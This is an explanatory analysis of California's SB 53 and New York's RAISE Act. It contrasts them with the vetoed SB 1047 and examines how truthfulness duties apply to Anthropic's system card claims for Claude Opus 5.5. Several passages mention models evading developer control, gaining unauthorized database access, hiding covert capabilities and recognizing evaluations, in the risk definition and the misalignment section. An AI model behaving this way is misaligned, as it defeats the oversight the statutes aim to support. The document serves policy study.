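# Truthfulness duties in place of safety showings: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

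## SB 1047: the safety showing that California considered and rejected

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require a large developer to publish a framework of its own protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risk from frontier models, the largest and most capable AI models. The developer must follow the framework and report certain safety incidents to the state, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk or how it handles it. Neither statute requires the developer to show that a model is safe.

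In August 2024, both houses of the California Legislature passed a stricter bill than SB 53. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, and SB 53 grew out of that veto. The two bills differ mostly in who must establish what about a model, and in what happens if no one can establish it.

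### Burden of proof and four kinds of duty

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence does not settle a question. In an American civil suit, the plaintiff usually has to persuade the court that the claim is more likely true than not, so the defendant wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. Legislatures can place the burden elsewhere. A drug company has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, so a drug stays off the market if too little is known about it. Most consumer goods can be sold without this step, and an injured buyer or a public authority must show afterwards what was wrong with them.

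Suppose a developer tests whether a model it has trained could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and the model fails most of the tasks. But the testers had only two weeks and never tried fine-tuning the model (training it further on specialized data), which might have brought out abilities that ordinary prompting missed. The kind of duty the law imposes determines what the developer may do next.

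To make a safety showing, a developer must demonstrate, to a stated standard, that a model's risk is acceptable before training, using or releasing it. Two weeks of inconclusive testing will probably not meet that standard, so the developer has to wait. Under a duty of reasonable care, the developer must act as a careful developer would in the circumstances, which might mean testing for longer or releasing the model to a few vetted customers first. If the state thinks the developer did too little, the state normally has to prove it. Under a duty to follow its own published plan, what the developer must do depends on the plan's wording. A developer that promised fine-tuning tests before release breaks its promise by skipping them, but one that promised only "appropriate evaluations" probably does not. Under a truthfulness duty, the developer may release the model and, where no other rule requires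 a report, say nothing about the tests. It may also report that they were inconclusive, but it may not claim that they ruled the danger out.

In practice, the duties differ in how much they make a developer find out. A safety showing can't succeed until somebody has answered the pathogen question. A truthfulness duty requires only that the developer's statements match what it has reason to believe, so a developer that has investigated little can comply by claiming little. Real statutes mix these duties, and SB 1047 contained elements of all four.

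### The April 2024 text: excluding a hazardous capability

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The April 16 text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) came closest to requiring a safety showing. Earlier drafts required a developer to decide, before training a model above the size threshold, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". The April amendments renamed this a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. To claim it, a developer still had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, after allowing for a safety margin and for modifications after training.

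A hazardous capability meant an ability to enable certain harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. These harms were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; and the same amount of damage from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human. Other threats of comparable severity also counted. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out, so the developer in the pathogen example could not have claimed the exemption based on its two weeks of tests.

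A developer could claim an exemption before or after training. Before training, a model qualified if the developer expected it to score lower on every relevant benchmark, and have no greater general capability, than another model that either clearly lacked hazardous capabilities or was already exempt. To claim an exemption after training, the developer had to test the model's capabilities. In both cases, it had to send a certification, under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. The certification had to give the basis for the developer's conclusion and, after testing, the methods and results. A developer that made an honest mistake about a model exempted before training faced little consequence if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. But an exemption gave no protection if the developer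 had ignored a risk, or a weakness in its tests, that another developer of a comparable model had already identified.

A developer without an exemption needed a safety and security protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" either that the model would have no hazardous capability or that the safeguards would prevent critical harm. It could not start training or release the model while an unreasonable risk remained. Each year its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to certify compliance to the Division, again under penalty of perjury. The certification had to cover the model's actual or possible hazardous capabilities, the test results, and the risk that the protocol would be insufficient even if everyone followed it.

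Even this version, unlike the FDA's system, would have let developers release a model without the Division's permission. A developer would have had to reach a conclusion about its model and swear to it. The Division would have reviewed these certifications, published summaries and advised the Attorney General. To stop a developer, the Attorney General would have had to sue and prove that the developer's conclusion was unreasonable. A court could have ordered a full shutdown, and penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

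### The August 2024 text: reasonable care and a ban on unreasonable risk

Over the summer, amendments set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047*, eliminated the exemption. In August, further amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes this change as a relaxation. Many of the August changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The new wording shifted the standard from a result, that the model or its safeguards will hold, to the developer's conduct. A developer can take reasonable care and still produce a dangerous model.

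The final text applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and to costly fine-tuned versions of them. Before training, the developer had to adopt a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions and ensure that staff followed it as written. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer also had to record the tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and take reasonable care in implementing safeguards. A separate provision banned use or release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The list of critical harms was close to April's, with the same $500 million figure.

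Developers now had to submit a statement of compliance to the Attorney General instead of the Frontier Model Division, within 30 days of first using or releasing a model and every year afterwards. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it. The statement was no longer made under penalty of perjury, but it still had to assess the harms that the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fall short. The signing officer also had to describe how he or she had checked compliance, including the materials reviewed.

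A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of comparably powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. A developer could have followed its protocol fully and still lost because the protocol was poor, which could not happen under a law that enforces only the protocol.

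The Attorney General could recover penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones, but only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million. Injunctions carried no such condition, so the state could in principle have gone to court before anyone was harmed.

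To enforce the ban on release, the state would still have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. With evidence as thin as that in the pathogen example, the ban alone might not have stopped the release. But the developer could have been liable earlier, because it would have had to assess the risk, keep records detailed enough for others to replicate the assessment, and send the Attorney General its estimate of the danger, signed by an officer. Truthfulness had a minor place in SB 1047. Its clause on false or materially misleading statements covered only statements about the protocol that already violated another provision of state law.

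### The veto and the working group

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialized models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and therefore applied strict standards to basic functions of large models. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

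Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors. His complaint about size did not last, since SB 53, which he signed a year later, also selects models by the computing power used to train them. His demand for evidence had more effect because it led to a working group. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's supporters Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action called the veto a setback for responsible AI development and promised further legislation.

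Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), appeared on June 17, 2025, and based its principles on "trust but verify", under which developers assess and manage the risks of their own models and disclose what they do, and outsiders get the means to check. Swift (2025), in *California AI report urges 'trust-but-verify' rules for most powerful models*, counted eight principles, including greater transparency about how developers design and train models and independent assessment of potential harms. Many companies had already voluntarily published safety frameworks, but according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive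 Regulatory Framework*, the report found much of the existing transparency performative and pointed to "systemic opacity in key areas".

The report endorsed no particular bill. Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, which until then had covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. His press release of July 9, 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the new provisions as drawn from the working group and as turning developers' voluntary commitments into law.

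Legislators then scaled back the bill, as described in *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that September. They cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, exempted statements from the truthfulness duty if they were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, and dropped a requirement for independent audits. Without the audits, the enacted law reflected the working group's emphasis on trust more than its emphasis on verification. The committee said the changes addressed "opposition concerns", while *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

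### Whom and what the two statutes cover

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. SB 1047 defined a regulated computing cluster as one with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that rate would take about eleven and a half days to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations.

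Most of the heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Legislators had raised that figure from $100 million. A smaller company that trains a model past the computing threshold must still publish a short transparency report at release, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not have to publish a framework. The revenue test measures a company's ability to bear the cost of compliance, so two equally dangerous models can carry different obligations.

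Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property damage or loss above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
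- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and losses in share value. It is narrower than SB 1047's list of critical harms because its property damage threshold is twice as high and it omits the category for other harms of comparable severity. A long series of unrelated frauds, each costing a few million dollars, would not qualify however large the total.

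The RAISE Act, as New York amended it before its effective date, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. In both states, the definition determines the subject on which developers must publish, report and avoid misleading statements, but it doesn't limit what they may release. The Assembly committee said that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and that developers have to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risk.

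### The case for disclosure

The argument for this approach begins with the limits of testing. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by bringing it out, but failing to bring it out is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because a better prompt, more time, additional tools or fine-tuning might have succeeded. SB 1047's April text therefore required developers to allow for later modifications. But nobody can list in advance the modifications that strangers will try, and it is hard to see what evidence would have ruled out dangerous ones. The easier route, comparison with an existing model, was unavailable for the models that mattered most, because they outperformed every earlier model.

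Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, say policymakers face an evidence dilemma: acting early may entrench rules that do not work, and waiting may leave society exposed. They argue that SB 53 eases the dilemma by generating evidence that can inform better rules. Because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies gain the power to verify their claims. The report defends an approach that some of its writers have ties to, though its argument does not depend on those ties. Cuéllar, one of the writers, co-led the governor's working group and now works at Anthropic, and another has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services (OES), which receives incident reports under SB 53.

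John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market research organization, argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. A test written into a statute in 2024 would have worked poorly for the models of 2026, whereas a duty to publish and follow a framework lets the developer replace the test.

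Another objection concerns the office that would receive a safety showing. Ball argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that no single licensing body could master the range of risks from a general-purpose technology, and that a license would concentrate too much power in an office open to political pressure. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and has since joined OpenAI, also rejects pure laissez-faire. His worry finds some support in a federal process that De Mooy (2026) describes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The process began under an executive order of June 2026 and would give agencies access to models for up to thirty days before release. As of August it had no published criteria or timelines. Without these, a developer cannot know what it has to show, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has shown it. De Mooy still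 considers pre-release review reasonable in principle, and she recommends published thresholds and fixed timelines rather than abolishing it.

### Who should carry the uncertainty

Critics of disclosure start from the same uncertainty but argue that the developer should bear the burden of it. The developer decides to build the model, profits from it, controls access to it and can pay for more tests, while the people whom a pathogen would kill can do none of this. If the law requires no safety showing, a developer can release a model despite unresolved doubts about its safety, and the public bears the risk. In an earlier analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make mitigation impossible if capabilities jumped suddenly. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*,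 Wheeler argues that public policy has to ensure that AI companies consider the public interest when they make decisions.

Incentives strengthen the objection. A developer that must show its model is safe has a reason to investigate the risks, because it cannot release the model otherwise. Under a truthfulness duty, a developer may be better off not investigating. If it never tries fine-tuning its model on pathogen data, it gets no alarming result and can honestly say that it knows of none.

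Defenders of disclosure can reply that a safety showing would not have fixed this. The developer would have written the tests, passed them and signed the statement, and the certificate would have meant little because the state lacked the expertise to object. They can add that much of the danger arises after release, in places the developer never sees. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that industries that use AI must also manage its risks, and that model developers cannot and should not be expected to do so alone.

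These replies work well against the April text but are weaker against the version Newsom vetoed. By August, SB 1047 had replaced the requirement to rule out a hazardous capability with requirements for an assessment, replicable records and reasonable care. A developer could meet these requirements with imperfect tests, and the bill left room to report that the answer was uncertain. Anthropic told Newsom on August 21, 2024, that the amended bill likely presented "a feasible compliance burden" for companies like itself. The argument from speed is also weaker, because a standard of reasonable care changes with industry practice and the bill provided for annual revision of its computing thresholds. The veto therefore blocked a duty to investigate and keep records, which the science of 2024 could support, along with a ban whose limits were harder to define.

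The evidence has also changed since the veto. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, and that models have exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases. They expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment, which is close to a safety showing. Congress has a bill before it that contains a version of one, the proposed FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the commentator newsletter amuse on X, the bill would require licensed private organizations to judge whether a developer's framework, if followed as written, keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The requirement would apply only to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development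 spending over three years. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs the House's work on the subject, wants mandatory government review instead.

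## SB 53: what a developer must publish and may not misstate

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added section 22757.12 to the state's Business and Professions Code. This section is the bill's main provision and contains the rules on the framework, the transparency report, redactions and truthful statements. SB 53 involves no licensed assessor and no government review before release.

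### Ten topics and a duty to follow the plan

A large frontier developer must post its framework prominently on its website. The framework has to apply to the developer's frontier models and describe how the developer "approaches" each of these topics:

- drawing on national standards, international standards and industry best practices;
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
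- applying safeguards in response to those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
- protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's output) from tampering and theft by insiders or outsiders;
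- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- governing the company internally so that staff carry out these processes;
- assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" third-party assessment, so one that never hires outside testers could arguably comply by writing that it relies on its own staff. A developer must also describe its thresholds, but it chooses where to set them. One might add safeguards once a model can help a biology student reproduce a known pathogen, while another might wait until a model rivals leading virologists.

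A page of assurances that the company takes safety seriously would probably not be enough, because the Act defines a framework as documented protocols. Courts must also construe the Act liberally in line with its purposes, and the California Legislature found that some developers' voluntary reporting had been inadequate. These arguments would help the state against a framework with no method of assessment, but much less against one with a weak method, because the Act sets no standard for judging the method. The Legislature wrote in its findings that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, but it did not make such care a duty.

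The developer must also "implement" its framework, by setting up the teams and procedures it describes, and "comply with" it, by following those procedures each time they apply. A single lapse violates the Act even if the model turns out to be harmless.

The developer can change its framework, which it must review at least once a year. It must publish any materially modified version, with a justification, within 30 days of the modification, so it could apparently loosen a threshold, release a model under the looser version and publish the change weeks later. The Act sets no specific test for the justification, but because the justification is a statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk, it must not be materially misleading.

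### The transparency report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It does not include sharing the model mainly so that outsiders can help develop or evaluate it. A model used only by the company's own staff therefore needs no public report, although large developers send confidential internal-use summaries to OES. A large developer mostly decides for itself which modifications require a report, because its own framework defines when a modification is substantial enough.

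Every frontier developer must state its website, a way for people to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these requires the developer to have examined the model for danger. A large frontier developer must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfill the framework. It can put all of this in a system card or model card, which developers customarily publish with a new model.

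The report is due by the model's release, so outsiders have no right to read it before the public can use the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that model cards vary widely in detail and depth, which can give readers the false impression that some models are inherently safer than others. The Legislature called in its findings for "standardized, and objective reporting", but the Act sets no format, length or unit of measurement for the summaries and only encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice. If two developers ran identical tests, one could publish a hundred pages and the other a single page, and both might comply.

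### What the Act does not require

SB 53 sets no minimum safety threshold and requires no specific test. Developers don't need state approval to release a model, and they file nothing with the state beforehand. They post the framework and the transparency report on their own websites, so web pages that describe a pre-release filing or approval under SB 53 are wrong. If a model crosses the most serious threshold in a developer's framework, only that framework can prevent its release.

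Unlike SB 1047, section 22757.12 also imposes no general duty to keep test records. A developer that runs a test, summarizes it accurately and deletes the underlying data does not violate the section unless its framework promised to keep that data.

A developer may redact the documents it publishes under the section where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, which is the only retention rule. According to the committee's analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to having to justify redactions at all. They argued that the bill should not have required the disclosure of trade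 secrets, cybersecurity information and other confidential material.

Developers may rarely need to redact much, because the transparency report calls for summaries. A developer worried about enabling misuse can write "the model completed two of nine steps" and leave out which steps. Arguably, this is not a redaction, so the developer doesn't have to justify the omission or retain the missing details. The five-year retention rule therefore preserves the most evidence about developers that write detailed documents and then redact parts of them.

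### The truthfulness duty, part by part

Subdivision (e) bars every frontier developer, large or small, from materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk that its frontier models pose and about how it handles that risk. It also prohibits a large frontier developer from making such a statement about its implementation of, or compliance with, its framework. Neither prohibition applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

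The prohibition covers only the developer's own statements. An outside tester that wrongly calls a model safe does not violate the Act, but the developer may violate it by repeating the claim as its own. The Act does not specify when an employee's remark counts as the company's statement, so a court would presumably apply the ordinary rules on who may speak for a company. The prohibition applies to statements in any format, including system cards, launch posts, interviews with the chief executive and confidential summaries to OES.

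The duty covers only statements on the listed subjects, which the definition of catastrophic risk keeps narrow. A false claim about a model's political bias or its safety for children would fall outside subdivision (e), though other laws might apply. The definition covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, so a claim about how much a model helps a human hacker who directs each step may not concern catastrophic risk. A claim about the same level of help with a biological weapon would.

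The two prohibitions overlap, so a developer's size affects what it may say less than it might seem. Suppose a startup has trained a model past the computing threshold but earns only $80 million a year. It publishes a voluntary safety plan and announces that it ran every test in the plan, although its staff skipped the pathogen tests. The prohibition on misstating compliance with a framework covers only large developers, but the general prohibition probably applies, because the announcement is also about how the startup manages catastrophic risk. The extra rule for large developers matters for claims less directly about that risk, such as a false claim to have held every staff training session the framework promised. Size matters more for enforcement, because the Act's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers.

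The Act does not define materiality. Courts in securities cases ask whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. But customers, researchers, officials and the public also read system cards, and a detail that one group ignores may be decisive for another. Still, reporting 40 correct answers on a test when the model gave 41 would rarely be material, while reporting that a model failed a weapons-knowledge test it had passed almost certainly would be.

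A statement can mislead without being false. In the pathogen example, the developer tested for two weeks without fine-tuning. If two weeks counts as extensive, the developer could truthfully write that "extensive testing found no evidence of meaningful assistance to amateurs." A reader would still believe that the tests were likely to reveal the ability if it existed. Disclosing the length of the tests and the lack of fine-tuning would correct that impression without changing the result.

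### Good faith, and who has to prove it

Neither prohibition requires proof that the developer knew a statement was false. The developer's state of mind matters only under the exception, which covers statements that were both honest and reasonable under the circumstances. If an executive calls a model harmless and sincerely believes it but has seen no test results, the statement is honest but probably not reasonable. The exception also does not protect an executive who publishes a well-supported conclusion while privately disbelieving it, because the statement is not honest.

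The Act does not say who must prove these conditions, and the question is unsettled. Under section 500 of California's Evidence Code, each party generally has to prove the facts essential to its own claim or defense, so the answer depends on whether good faith is a defense or its absence is part of the state's claim. The wording favors treating good faith as a defense, because the exception is in a separate paragraph and exempts statements that the prohibition would otherwise cover. The developer also has the best evidence of what its staff knew. But the Assembly committee's summary says that honest and reasonable statements are not "materially false or misleading" statements at all, so the state might have to prove that a statement was dishonest or unreasonable. Elsewhere in the same analysis, the committee calls the rule an exemption, so the legislative history supports both readings.

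SB 53 does assign a burden of proof elsewhere. Once a whistleblower makes an initial showing of retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A developer could argue that the Legislature knew how to place the burden on companies and chose not to for statements. The state could answer that the ordinary rule for exceptions already places the burden on the developer.

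Who bears the burden of proof affects how developers keep records. Suppose a developer says publicly that a model cannot help an amateur make a pathogen, the statement turns out to be wrong, and nobody can reconstruct the tests behind it. If the developer has to prove that the statement was honest and reasonable, the missing records count against it, and careful lawyers will tell other developers to keep theirs. If the state has to prove that the statement was dishonest or unreasonable, the missing records protect the developer. SB 53 has no general record-keeping rule to make up for this.

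### An indirect duty to investigate

*California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry awaiting peer review in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, summarizes the Act as requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks, among other things. No provision states that duty outright, but it arises from several provisions combined.

A large developer must describe in its framework how it assesses models against its thresholds, and it must follow that description, including by running any test the framework calls for. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of the assessment and its results, so it cannot omit an alarming result from a test the framework required. The summary is also a statement about catastrophic risk. If it proves materially wrong, the developer can rely on the good-faith exception only if the statement was reasonable, which is hard to argue if nobody had a basis for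 it.

How much a developer needs to investigate depends on what it wants to say. To say "We ran three tests and the model failed all of them," it needs to run three tests and read the scores honestly. To say "The model cannot meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon," it needs to do far more, including trying to bring out hidden abilities and having some reason to think those attempts would have succeeded if the abilities were there.

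A developer can also write a framework that requires no new assessment for some new models. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, published in 2025 before SB 53 took effect, describes two conditions under which the company's policy at the time required new evaluations. Either the model was notably more capable on automated tests in risky domains, equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of bringing out a model's capabilities had accumulated. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition compared with its predecessor, so the policy required no new evaluations, but Anthropic voluntarily ran automated tests and described them in the card.

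A rule like this can be sensible, because repeating expensive tests on a nearly identical model may reveal little. Applying it also takes some measurement, since the developer has to know whether the new model is notably more capable. But if an SB 53 framework contained the same rule and a model fell below both triggers, the developer would have no new assessment to summarize and could truthfully report that its framework required none. SB 53 would not have required the voluntary tests, and the developer could argue that it did not have to publish their results, since the transparency report covers assessments conducted under the framework.

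### The risk findings for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and its system card on September 22, 2026. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes findings on chemical and biological weapons, AI research, misalignment and cyberattacks. There is no indication that any of these findings is false, but each is a different kind of claim, and each kind could mislead in a different way.

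Anthropic assessed the model under its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework. The company would violate SB 53 if it broke whichever document serves as its framework under the Act. A misleading statement about a purely voluntary policy could also violate the Act if the statement concerned the management of catastrophic risk, even though breaking the policy itself would not.

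#### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to novel ones. This is partly a statement about Anthropic's own conduct, because "treat" describes how the company has classified the model. Anthropic also says it is deploying the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Such statements would be misleading if a developer had quietly switched off the safeguards for some customers, or if its specialists had concluded that the model had reached CB-2 and the card left this out.

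For the CB-2 judgment, Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it had released three weeks earlier. It found only modest differences across its evaluations and no improvement on several weaknesses that it had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1, and it says these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human expertise. Because Anthropic says only "several", readers can't tell how the new model did on any other weaknesses. Such a statement would mislead if the model had overcome the most important weaknesses and the developer mentioned only the rest.

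Because of the comparison, any gap in the evidence on Mythos 5.1 also affects the finding on Opus 5.5. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique on the forum LessWrong, encourages Anthropic to develop new CB-2 evaluations with third parties, run more evaluations with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated CB-2 evaluation was an RNA design task Anthropic introduced in May 2026. SB 53 required Anthropic to follow its framework and summarize the results, but it did not require any of the additional work the reviewers recommend.

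Anthropic also decides what CB-2 means. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, criticized an earlier change to the definition in 2026. By his account, the threshold had covered models that could significantly help threat actors, and it now covered only those that could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". He considered the new threshold strictly harder to reach, and objected that Anthropic called the change a clarification in the Opus 4.8 system card but a revision in the policy itself. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, such as describing the danger better. Under SB 53, though, the statement that a model "does not have CB-2 capabilities" can be accurate under one version of a policy and inaccurate under another, even if the model's test scores are the same. If the definition is part of a developer's SB 53 framework, the developer may change it as long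 as it publishes the change and a justification that does not mislead.

#### Automating AI research

Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 is at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1 in AI research and development but remains far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. It also reports that its internal measures do not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. This second claim is about what the measures show, so it would mislead if they could not have detected a doubling. It would also mislead if the pace had doubled for several months and Anthropic relied on a strained reading of "sustained" to leave this out.

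The claim may not concern catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, because faster AI research does not by itself cause deaths and the definition requires a single incident of a listed kind. The rule for large developers may still apply if the developer's framework includes such a threshold, because the claim is then about compliance with the framework.

Anthropic also writes that external testing produced findings consistent with its conclusion. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names two of the outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR, a research organization that measures the capabilities of AI systems. METR (2026) reports that it received no payment and ran five tasks during ten business days of access to the model. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on the final version. The evaluation was preliminary and concerned whether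 AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic. METR did not intend it to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, and its summary does not assess whether the model has particular alignment properties.

"Consistent with" is therefore weaker than "confirmed by", and a developer that claimed confirmation from an evaluation on these terms would risk misleading readers. SB 53 required Anthropic to summarize the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but did not require it to involve any. The law also sets no rules on how much time or access evaluators must have, or on whether the developer may edit their summary.

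#### Misalignment

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic's overall assessment "remains" that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, and it refers readers to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, for the reasons. This is an opinion, and Anthropic gives no number for "low". It could still mislead if the people who made the assessment did not believe it, or if they knew of evidence against it that Anthropic failed to mention. The word "remains" also implies that reasons published before the model's release still apply to the model.

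The argument in the August report consists of eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment which Anthropic has not noticed is "very unlikely". The claim about misalignment rests on four supporting claims, which concern experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, the training of the models in question, and the alignment assessment. Each of the four concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderately strong reasons can add up to a strong one if they are largely independent, but to much less if the same blind spot affects all of them.

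Anthropic acknowledges among the report's limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and might recognize evaluations more often than it thinks. Stating these limitations makes the finding more informative and harder to attack as misleading. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to quantify the risk or have anyone check how it combined its reasons, and the law sets no level of risk that would have been too high for release.

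#### Cyberattacks

On cyberattacks, Anthropic writes that it sees no indication that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities. It also reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a very serious way around the model's safeguards. Both statements would be literally true of a developer that had barely looked, but they would then mislead readers, who assume a serious search. Anthropic evidently did look, although the Act did not determine how thorough its search had to be. It describes an internal suite of cyber evaluations on which the model matched or exceeded both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every test it reports.

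The truthfulness duty also covers the launch post. In it, Anthropic calls Opus 5.5 the best-performing model so far on its automated behavioral audit and adds that its alignment testing "still has limits". Without that qualification, a reader might take the best score on a company's own test as proof that the model is well aligned.

### Does the duty reward silence?

A truthfulness duty could discourage disclosure, because a developer that makes fewer claims has fewer to get wrong. If every detailed sentence in a system card could lead to a lawsuit, lawyers might cut the card down to what the law requires, and the public would know less than it did when disclosure was voluntary. That would work against the bill's aim, which the committee described as preventing a repeat of what happened with tobacco, whose makers concealed their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer.

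The objection is largely right for smaller frontier developers. Their transparency reports need only the seven basic items, none of which requires mentioning catastrophic risk. A developer that says nothing about catastrophic risk makes no statement that could violate the truthfulness duty.

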